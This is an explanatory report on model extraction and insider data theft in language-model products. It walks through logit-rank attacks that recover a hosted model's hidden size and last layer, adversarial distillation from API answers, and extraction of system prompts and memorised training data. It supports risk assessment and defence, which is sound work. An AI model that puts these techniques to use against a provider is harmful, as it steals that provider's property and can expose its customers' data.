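# Model Extraction and Insider Data Theft in Language-Model Products: Assessing the Risk and Choosing Controls

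## What a language-model product holds and who could take it

A company that sells access to a language model can lose what it owns, or what it holds for its customers, through model extraction or insider data theft. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters, or reproducing its behaviour, by querying it. Insider data theft happens when an insider, meaning someone with authorised access such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's employee, misuses that access to take data or lets someone else do so. Risk assessments often rate both as unlikely but very costly. Whether that rating is right for a given company depends first on what the company has and who can get at it.

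### From request to answer

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it by running very large amounts of text through a network of simple processing units. Whenever the network predicts wrongly, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. A finished model is essentially a large file of weights plus some code, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Making the file is the expensive part. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

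A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and customers reach it only by sending requests. The requests travel through an API, the interface between the customers' software and the model. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download instead, in which case guarding a particular copy has no further point.)

Suppose a customer's software sends a question about which of last month's invoices are overdue, along with a secret key that identifies the account. The provider's servers check the key and count the request against the account's rate limit, a cap on how many requests or tokens the account may use in a given time. They then add the system instructions, which tell the model what role to play and what to refuse, along with the earlier turns of the conversation and often passages from the customer's own files. Software splits all of this text into tokens, which are words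 or pieces of words. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, puts the average at about four tokens for every three words.

The tokens go to a machine that has the weights in memory. There the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary that could come next. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

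If there were only three candidates, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The server picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Before the answer, many recent models produce a reasoning trace, intermediate text that works through the problem. Providers often hide this trace from customers. The server returns the answer through the API, and most products save a copy of the exchange in a log.

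Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text. These probabilities make extraction easier, because a list of them carries much more information about the weights than a single chosen word does.

### What there is to take

Most discussions of theft start with the weights. RAND's researchers concentrate on them because they combine everything that went into training, including computing power, data and algorithmic improvements. They cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief can also escape the provider's restrictions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights, so someone who has the file can remove them and pass on an unrestricted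 version. Citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, RAND counted one case by early 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

A company that runs a language model needs its weights in several places. RAND lists five environments: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. It also lists copies nobody meant to keep, such as leftover snapshots from training or a researcher's temporary duplicate. Serving customers puts the weights in more places. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of AI chips, describes models running on rented chips and in shared data centres across many locations, with the same weights in place through millions of requests. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026),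 a model used only inside the developer is probably no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. The people who can reach the weights are the engineers who train, study and serve the model, and anyone who administers the storage. Some experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

The model's behaviour is a separate asset, and every paying customer has access to it because each answer reveals part of it. An outsider can collect enough answers to train a model that imitates the original. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is called distillation, an ordinary technique that developers use on their own models. It is called adversarial distillation when someone does it to a hosted model against the provider's terms or access rules.

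Training data sits in the developer's storage, where the staff who gather, clean and label it have access. RAND notes that developers often scrape such data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and a rival could do the same. Examples that a company paid experts to write, or records that a client supplied for a custom model, are much harder to replace. Fragments of the data also remain in the model's weights, because models memorise some of what they process in training. Getting a model to reproduce this text is called training-data extraction. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that rare or unusually formatted text, such as email addresses and phone numbers, is disproportionately at risk, so personal details can be exposed even when the average rate of memorisation looks low.

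Customer conversations and files accumulate as the product runs. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Stored conversations, uploaded files and the searchable collections that customers build from them stay until the customer deletes them. For up to 24 hours, the machines that run the model may also store encrypted intermediate results from a prompt to avoid repeating work. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs, although some features still store data. Anthropic likewise deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions that include legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and files that customers choose to store.

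According to its enterprise privacy page, as captured in July 2026 by ConductAtlas, an archive of company policies, OpenAI limits access to stored API data to authorised employees who need it for engineering support, abuse investigations or legal compliance, and to specialised outside contractors. OpenAI also promises to encrypt data in storage and in transit, and not to train on business data by default. This encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but it does little against a support engineer whose job includes reading the decrypted text. Providers keep logs partly to catch abusive customers, but the longer they keep them, the more data an insider could take.

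System instructions are the smallest item, often a page or two of text, but they can take months of trial and error to develop. Zhao and colleagues count carefully engineered ones among an application's significant commercial assets. The firm keeps them in its code or configuration files, where the staff who maintain the product can read them. The model receives them along with customers' requests, so a customer may also get the model to reveal them.

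Besides these five assets, a company holds the know-how behind better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) deals with this know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, so a company cannot gather all of it on a few guarded servers as it can with its weights.

### Customers, intruders and insiders

A customer who only sends queries has a valid account and sees only the model's answers. Security researchers call this black-box access. Such a customer can use queries to copy the model's behaviour and extract memorised training data and system instructions. Queries can also reveal some information about the weights, though Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. The customer should not be able to see other customers' conversations, but many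 customers share the same infrastructure, and the provider's software has to keep their data separate.

An intruder has no right to be in the provider's systems and must break in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier. The intruder must then move the data out. Moving data out of an organisation's systems without permission is called exfiltration, and it can be the hardest step when the file is large. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers an attacker who has already taken over a server and can read unencrypted weights, but still has to send them out over the network, where the file's size may reveal the theft. The paper distinguishes this case from distillation and from a physical insider who could copy the weights to a USB drive.

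Insiders already have access that an intruder would need to gain. RAND's interviewees disagreed on many points, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. They also worried about "break glass" access, meaning emergency or administrative rights that bypass the usual layers of protection. People with these rights may work in legal or operations departments, some of which have little technical training, so a list of engineers will not include everyone with this access.

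These categories overlap in practice. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to real systems, treats an insider and an outsider with a developer's stolen credentials as a single adversary when it considers tampering with training data on company premises. Either could presumably copy the data as well. Someone who steals a customer's API key looks like that customer to the system and may be able to open the customer's stored files. The categories are still useful because they describe what each person can do at the start, which affects which controls will work. For example, a rate limit slows a customer but doesn't stop an administrator from copying a disk.

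### Developers and firms that build on an API

Much of the above applies only to developers, the companies that train a model and hold its weights. Many more firms build on another company's model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that designs a customer-service chatbot powered by another company's AI system. The chatbot's designer has no weights to lose, but it does have system instructions, an API key, and its customers' questions and records, which may sit both in its own database and in the provider's logs.

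A firm can add a good deal of its own material to a product without holding any model weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats weights as part of the model, whereas a database from which the product retrieves documents may be part of the surrounding system but contains data, not trained parameters. A retailer that connects a rented model to ten years of order history therefore has data that could be stolen, but no weights. Fine-tuning, or further training on a firm's own examples, is a middle case. If the firm does it through the provider's API, the adjusted model normally stays with the provider. If the firm downloads a public model and adjusts it in-house, it has weights worth stealing, or at least the part that differs from the public version.

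An assessment should describe the whole deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) divides a deployment into six elements: the model, the software that assembles the prompt, the data sources the system can reach, its tools and outside connections, its authority to act, and the people and procedures that oversee it and respond to incidents. Two firms using the same model can have very different exposure because the other five elements differ between them.

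### An invented firm

This section uses a fictional company for worked examples. The company trained a model with 70 billion parameters and hosts it on its own machines. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the weights take up 140 GB. The company serves 40,000 business accounts, which together send 1.5 million requests a day, or about 37 per account. It has 400 staff, of whom 12 can read conversation logs.

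RAND assumes that frontier models run to terabytes and that their size helps the defender. Size protects the example firm's model much less, because its 140 GB fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief might settle for an even smaller copy. RAND advises assuming that a model stored at 4 bits per parameter would still perform decently, which would reduce this one to 35 GB.

The twelve employees who can read the logs make up 3 per cent of the staff. If the firm keeps its logs for 30 days, in line with the defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic, these employees can read about 45 million exchanges, while an average customer can see about 1,100 of its own. An insider who took the logs would have the customers' secrets and also a set of questions and answers for distillation, which could train another model to reproduce part of the original's behaviour.

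| Asset and where the firm keeps it | Customer who only sends queries | Intruder | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: serving machines, research copies, backups | Partial recovery at most | The whole file, if it can leave over the network unnoticed | The whole file, for staff with access to servers or storage; a portable drive may be enough |
| Behaviour: present in every answer | Can imitate it through distillation, within the account's rate limit | Can query through stolen customer keys or copy logged answers | Can copy logged answers in bulk, for the 12 log readers |
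| Training data: internal storage, with fragments in the weights | Memorised fragments | Whole collections, after reaching the storage | Whole collections, for staff who prepare them |
| Customer conversations and files: logs and file storage | Own account only, unless the separation between accounts fails | One account with a stolen key; many after reaching the logs | Logged conversations from any account, for the 12; stored files, for storage administrators |
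| System instructions: code and configuration files | Possibly, if the model reveals them | Full text, after reaching the code | Full text, for staff who maintain the product |

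## How a model's parameters are recovered through its interface

When an API returns precise numbers along with its answers, each number gives an attacker an equation in which the model's weights are the unknowns. With enough equations, the attacker may be able to solve for some of the weights. How many they can recover depends on the kind of model and on what the API returns.

### Solving a small model exactly

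The clearest case is older than large language models. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the prediction services that Amazon, Google and others were selling at the time. A common model on these services was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It takes $d$ input numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant $\beta$ and converts the total into a probability:

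$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta)}}$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can reverse the conversion:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w_1x_1+\dots+w_dx_d+\beta$$

This is a linear equation with $d+1$ unknowns, so an attacker can solve for them exactly with $d+1$ non-redundant queries.

Suppose a logistic regression model has two inputs, weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. The attacker sends the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the API returns probabilities of 0.622, 0.924 and 0.378. Applying the inverse of the logistic function to these probabilities gives 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first number is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. The attacker can then calculate the model's output for any input without paying for API queries.

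Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy models of this type, and never more than 113. At Google's prices that came to less than ten cents. The price did not depend on how much data the owner had used in training. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts on Amazon's live service, and copied one in 70 seconds with 650 queries. Extraction was harder but still possible when a service returned only the predicted category, without probabilities. For some types of model, the attack then took up to 100 times as many queries.

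### Why deep networks are harder

A neural network passes its inputs through several layers, with a non-linear step between them, so the equations are no longer linear. Tramèr and colleagues still copied a very small network, with 2,225 unknown weights, by searching for weights that reproduced its answers. Using 11,125 queries, they made a copy that agreed with the original on more than 99.9 per cent of test inputs. But a search like this can find weights that fit the answers and still differ from the original's.

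*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two goals an attacker may have. A copy has high accuracy if it gets the right answers on the task, and high fidelity if it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. If the original misjudges 10 loan applications in 100, an accurate copy may correct some of those mistakes, while a faithful copy repeats them. A competitor who wants a product needs accuracy, but someone who wants to study the model privately and find inputs that fool it needs fidelity.

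Training a copy on the original's answers works well for accuracy but tends to fall short on fidelity, because training involves random choices. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' tests, even an attacker with the original's exact training data could not get above about 93.4 per cent agreement. So they also tried to calculate the weights directly, for a network with one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative totals and pass positive totals through unchanged. Such a network's output consists of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks where one unit switches on, and the change in slope across it reveals that unit's weights, up to some ambiguities.

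The extraction took about 150,000 queries for a network with 12,500 parameters and 1.2 million for one with 100,000, or roughly 12 per parameter. The copy of the smaller network matched the original on all 10,000 test examples, and the copy of the larger one disagreed on two. The attacker gets an equivalent network, but its weights may differ from the original's, since doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

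Jagielski and colleagues explained why the method does not extend beyond one hidden layer. In a deeper network, the creases from all the layers appear together, making it hard to tell which layer produced each one. The attacker controls only the first layer's inputs, and small errors in that layer's weights grow in the layers after it. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that for some networks, the number of queries required grows exponentially with the network's width.

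Language models add further obstacles. Their inputs are tokens, so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to measure a slope. The models also contain components that the older attacks cannot handle, and their outputs are less precise. Even without these obstacles, extracting the example firm's 70-billion-parameter model at 12 queries per parameter would take 840 billion queries, which is more than 1,500 years of the firm's entire traffic.

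### The rank of the logits

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) got around most of these obstacles by starting from the model's output and targeting only the last layer.

Just before a language model produces its logits, it has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Call this list $h$ and its length $m$. The length is the model's hidden size, or width. The last layer multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

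$$z = Wh$$

If the vocabulary has $v$ tokens, $W$ has $v$ rows and $m$ columns, and $v$ is usually much larger than $m$. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same $m$ columns of $W$. The list may contain 100,000 numbers, but only $m$ of them can vary independently. Suppose an attacker collects the logits for $n$ different prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix $Q$:

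$$Q = [\,z_1 \; z_2 \; \cdots \; z_n\,] = W\,[\,h_1 \; h_2 \; \cdots \; h_n\,]$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a linear combination of the others. The rank of $Q$ cannot exceed $m$, the model's hidden size. With enough varied prompts the rank reaches $m$, so the attacker can find the hidden size by adding prompts until the rank stops growing.

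A model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of two is small enough to work through by hand. Let the secret last layer be

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

and let three prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (−1, 3). The attacker sees neither $W$ nor the hidden states, only the three lists of logits:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&3&-1\\2&1&3\\3&4&2\\4&7&1\\-1&2&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

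The third column is twice the first minus the second, and any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two columns. The rank is therefore two, which is the hidden size.

With thousands of columns, nobody can spot such mixtures by eye. A singular value decomposition, a standard calculation in linear algebra, factors the matrix as $Q = U\Sigma P^{\top}$ and produces singular values, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The number of non-zero singular values is the hidden size. For the toy matrix, the values are about 10.4, 5.8 and 0. On a real model, rounding makes the surplus values tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six models with public weights and were off by at most one on five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, and traced the gap to the model effectively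 using only 757 of its dimensions.

The same data reveal most of $W$. In the toy case the attacker can simply keep the first two columns of $Q$:

$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\4&7\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}=WG,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On real data, the first $m$ columns of $U\Sigma$ serve the same purpose with better numerical precision. In both cases the attacker recovers $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix. The attacker cannot determine $G$ from the logits alone, because $WG$ and $G^{-1}h$ produce the same logits as $W$ and $h$. For the third answer, the real model computes five logits from $W$ and the hidden state (−1, 3), and the attacker's version gets the same logits from $\tilde W$ and the hidden state (2, −1). Four of the ten numbers in the toy matrix therefore remain undetermined.

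### Results on OpenAI's models

No production API that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers set a logit bias, a number that the server adds to the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use logit bias to ban a word, for instance, or to limit answers to a fixed set of options. Logit bias also let the researchers push unlikely tokens into the visible top five, read their log-probabilities and subtract the bias they had added. One of the five served as a common reference point, so each query revealed four logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

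Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission and found the hidden size of each. OpenAI confirmed that all five figures were exactly right. They extracted the whole matrix $W$ only for the two oldest models, ada and babbage. For the other three, they estimated the cost of extracting it but did not do so, to protect the weights.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of extracting $W$ |
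|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Confirmed, not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Confirmed, not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The two extracted matrices were nearly identical to the real ones, with a typical error below 0.001 per entry once the researchers had allowed for the unknown $G$. They then deleted the data.

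*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently reports the same weakness. In February 2024, the researchers collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo, at an estimated cost of less than $1,000. The singular values of these outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. Because developers usually choose powers of two, and because corrupted answers can only raise the count, the researchers guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096. Models of that width typically have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo might use about that many for each token. OpenAI has not confirmed these inferences, though it did confirm Carlini and colleagues' figures.

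Finlayson and colleagues also argued that the leak can be useful. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, which customers can check to see whether a provider has quietly replaced the model or a company is reselling someone else's.

### What one layer is worth

The matrix $W$ turns hidden states into logits, but an attacker who has only $W$ cannot answer a question with it, because all the layers that produce the hidden states are missing. If the example firm's model had a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, $W$ would contain about 819 million numbers, or 1.2 per cent of the model's parameters. If the firm's API offered the same features that OpenAI's did, collecting enough logits to recover $W$ at four per query would take about 205 million queries, equal to 137 days of the firm's total traffic. Finding only the hidden size would take about 17 million queries,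 or 11 days of traffic, because the attacker would need logits for slightly more than 8,192 tokens per prompt instead of all 100,000.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, and no obvious way to reach the next one. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses a small artificial model to show that very different inner layers can produce identical outputs. In one matrix, 1,792 of the 2,048 degrees of freedom could vary without changing any logit, because the inputs never exercised that part of the layer. This doesn't prove the same for full-sized models, whose inputs are far more varied, but it does mean that cleverer queries might not be enough to recover the next layer.

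Reducing the remaining uncertainty about $W$ takes a lot of computation. Most models scale the hidden state to a fixed length before the last layer, so the possible logits lie on the surface of a many-dimensional ellipse. In principle, an attacker can fit that ellipse and narrow $G$ down from any invertible matrix to a rotation. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did this in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) for a model with a million parameters and a hidden size of 64. But the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size. At a hidden size of 4,096, the calculation would take about 69 billion times as long, and they consider it infeasible for production models.

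### How providers changed their interfaces

Before publishing, Carlini and colleagues notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable. Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were exposed, and both companies then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with a feature that repeated the prompt. That combination would have made extraction cheaper.

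The 2024 paper proposed several defenses. A provider can remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. It can also refuse requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on this extra cost. They thought removing logit bias altogether would be effective, because nobody knew how to recover full outputs without it, but warned that legitimate customers would lose a useful feature.

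Another option is to add noise to the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes disturbing them to hide the rank while keeping the model usable. Ordinary random noise may not hide the rank. In Khilar's toy model, it quickly spoiled the estimate of $W$, but the hidden size was still readable at the highest noise level tested.

Accounts disagree about what APIs reveal today. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now show only the log-probability of the token the model chose, and no longer allow logit bias. But *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models among those that expose the top 20 log-probabilities. In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues described OpenAI's APIs as still offering logit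 bias.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between endpoints, the separate addresses at which providers offer their models. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), Gemini's own API gave no log-probabilities, while Google's Vertex AI cloud service did for the same family of models. The best count, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), covers OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 per cent) returned log-probabilities, usually for up to 20 tokens. An assessor should therefore test each endpoint a company offers, including those run by resellers and cloud partners. The assessor should also check separately for logit bias, because a list of the top 20 tokens does not by itself give an attacker the full logits that the 2024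 method needs.

### Research since the changes

Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for the most restrictive of these interfaces. The method uses only the log-probability of each chosen token and the API's response time. They tested it on 32 models with public weights, ranging from 135 million to 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of hidden size were off by 23 per cent on average and exactly right for four models. Assuming the attacker already knew the hidden size, estimates of the number of layers and of total parameters were off by about 53 per cent on average for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

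This is much less than Carlini and colleagues obtained, and it costs far more. NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, with a median of about 400 billion tokens per model. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of a model's dimensions would cost $400,000. The largest runs drew a million samples for each of 20,000 prompts, or 20 billion calls, which is more than 36 years of the example firm's traffic. Ellis and colleagues also ran the models themselves, so their timing estimates have not yet been tested on the varied hardware and shifting load of a commercial service.

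Ellis and colleagues describe one cheaper way to estimate a model's size, a 2026 method by Li that infers the parameter count from how many questions about obscure facts the model answers correctly. The method needs only text output, so restricting log-probabilities does not prevent it. A provider that treats its model's approximate size as a secret should assume that a determined competitor can estimate it.

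Recovering the inner layers would be more serious, and research on it has sped up during 2026. A language model is a stack of blocks, each with an attention part that combines information from different tokens and a feed-forward part that processes the result. In January, *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analysed how to recover attention weights in a simplified setting and reported no immediate implications. By December, Zheng, Chen and Dong had recovered a complete block with just over a million parameters (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, 2026). They needed fewer than 0.5 queries per parameter, and the copy's outputs differed from the original's by less than 1 per cent even when the target used 16-bit arithmetic. They also cite work from November in which Lin and others recovered small models with several layers, using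 much more precise arithmetic than commercial services do.

These results remove some of the obstacles that stopped earlier researchers, notably attention and low precision, but the conditions are very different from those of a commercial API. Zheng and colleagues used an artificial block about 67,000 times smaller than the example firm's model. They knew its architecture, could feed it any list of numbers, and received its complete output each time. A customer of a hosted model can send only tokens, and sees at most a few probabilities after the last of many blocks.

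## How a model's behaviour is copied from its answers

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's answers and does not require recovering any of the teacher's weights. The student is often a model that anyone can download, and it can have a different number of layers and a different vocabulary from the teacher. Ordinary text is enough to train it, so restricting access to logits does little to prevent this kind of copying, although it blocks recovery of the last layer.

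Distillation works the same way whether or not the provider has agreed to it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that the image company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller versions that anyone can download, and that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers. Toner (2026), a researcher on AI policy, testified to the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the unauthorised distillation they detected as a breach of their terms of service.

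### From prompts to training data

Copying starts with choosing prompts. CNAS explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask and how often. A rival that wanted to copy only the example firm's skill with invoices would send thousands of questions, all about invoices. Prompts can come from published collections of questions, and another model can write variations on them.

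Next, the developer sends the prompts and saves each one with its answer. A model can produce different answers to the same prompt, and developers often collect more than one.

The developer then filters the answers to remove refusals, duplicates and mistakes. If the teacher answers 10,000 mathematics problems and gets 70 per cent right, a developer who already knows the solutions can keep only the 7,000 correct answers. The student then trains on data much more accurate than the teacher's full set of answers. Developers can check code in a similar way, by running tests on it. The tone of a letter has no such test, so they have to rely on human reviewers or another model's judgement.

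In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of training examples matters. They gathered about 59,000 questions, collected reasoning traces and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and picked 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. A public model with 32 billion parameters trained on those 1,000 solved 50 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave 37 per cent, and training on all 59,000 gave 53 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model trained on the carefully chosen 1,000 solved just one fewer than the model trained on the full set.

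This number affects whether a firm can detect copying from the volume of requests. An average customer of the example firm sends 1,000 requests in 27 days.

### The training step

Training a student on saved answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The student reads a prompt $x$ and the teacher's answer up to some point, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm compares this prediction with the token the teacher actually wrote. For an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$, the loss is

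$$L_{\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln q_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $q_\theta$ is the student's probability, $\theta$ stands for the student's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer so far. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. If the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.9 it would add only 0.11.

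Older forms of distillation use more information. As LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, points out, distillation traditionally meant training the student on the teacher's probabilities for all possible outputs, and only later came to include training on its text. With full probabilities the loss becomes

$$L_{\text{full}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{v} p(k\mid x,y_{<t})\,\ln q_\theta(k\mid x,y_{<t})$$

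where $p$ is the teacher's probability and $k$ runs over all $v$ tokens in the vocabulary.

If the teacher gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the full loss for this position is 0.90. It reaches its minimum of 0.83 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that sees only text gets one token, most likely the first, and learns nothing from that answer about how plausible the other two were. If the teacher samples from its own probabilities, the text loss has the same average as the full loss, so the student learns the same probabilities but from considerably noisier evidence. To estimate the first probability to within about 0.01, an outsider would have to sample the token at this position about 2,200 times.

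The probabilities in a teacher model's answers can teach a student model to recognise things missing from its training set. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, using a training set with no pictures of a 3. After they corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to certain 2s and 8s.

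A developer distilling its own model has the model's full next-token probabilities, but a customer of a hosted model usually has only the text and perhaps a few log-probabilities, and needs more answers to make up for the missing information. Matching full probabilities is also awkward when the two models split text into different tokens, whereas any model can train on plain text.

### What the early copies could do

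In *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2020) copied models built on BERT, a language model that Google had released for tasks such as classifying sentences and finding answers in a passage. Their prompts did not have to make sense. On a test of finding answers in Wikipedia passages, the original model scored 90.6 out of 100. A copy trained on its responses to random strings of words scored 79.1, and a copy trained on its responses to nonsense questions paired with real passages scored 86.1. The queries would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

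By 2023 the target could be a general chatbot. In *Model Leeching*, Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023) spent $50 on the API to collect ChatGPT's answers, and used them to train a much smaller model on a similar passage-reading test. The copy gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73 per cent of the time, and scored 87 on the measure that Krishna and colleagues used. It could not hold a conversation or write code, because the training data contained neither.

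A model trained on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers can pick up their confident, well-organised style without their accuracy. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned public models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. At first, human raters judged about 70 per cent of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. More targeted tests showed that the copies closed little or none of the gap between the public model and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data did not cover well. Raters who did not check the facts could not tell that the copies were less accurate. Adding more imitation data helped less than starting from a better public model.

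In the same study, a copy trained on answers aimed at one kind of factual question did improve on that kind. The 2023 results therefore suggest that a whole chatbot is hard to clone cheaply, but that a product that does one thing well may still be vulnerable to copying.

### What reasoning traces changed

The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number. A student model trained only on that number learns the answer but little that helps it solve other problems. A reasoning trace also contains the intermediate steps, including false starts and the checks that caught them, and the student trains on every token of it.

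*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the clearest comparison between copying a stronger model and learning by practice. DeepSeek trained a public model with 32 billion parameters in two separate runs. The first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to good results. After more than 10,000 steps, the model solved 47 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems. In the second run, DeepSeek fine-tuned the public model on about 800,000 examples, generated largely by its own larger model, R1, and it solved 72.6 per cent. R1 itself solved 79.8 per cent. For a model of this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning cost less and worked better than learning to reason by practice.

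These results contradict Gudibande and colleagues less than they seem to. The public models of 2025 were far stronger than those of 2023, and had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before fine-tuning. A thousand worked solutions cannot hold much knowledge, so Muennighoff and colleagues' student was probably learning to use knowledge it already had, by working for longer, testing its results and going back when something failed. Such training would not supply missing facts, but many commercially valuable skills, including programming and using software tools, depend heavily on working through a problem in steps.

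The price also fell to a level that many organisations can afford. If an answer with its trace takes 5,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $10, a thousand examples would cost $50 and 800,000 would cost $40,000. The example firm's servers would take about 13 hours to produce the larger set at their normal load. The buyer still needs a capable public model to start from, so the $40,000 replaces only the last part of a leading system's development cost.

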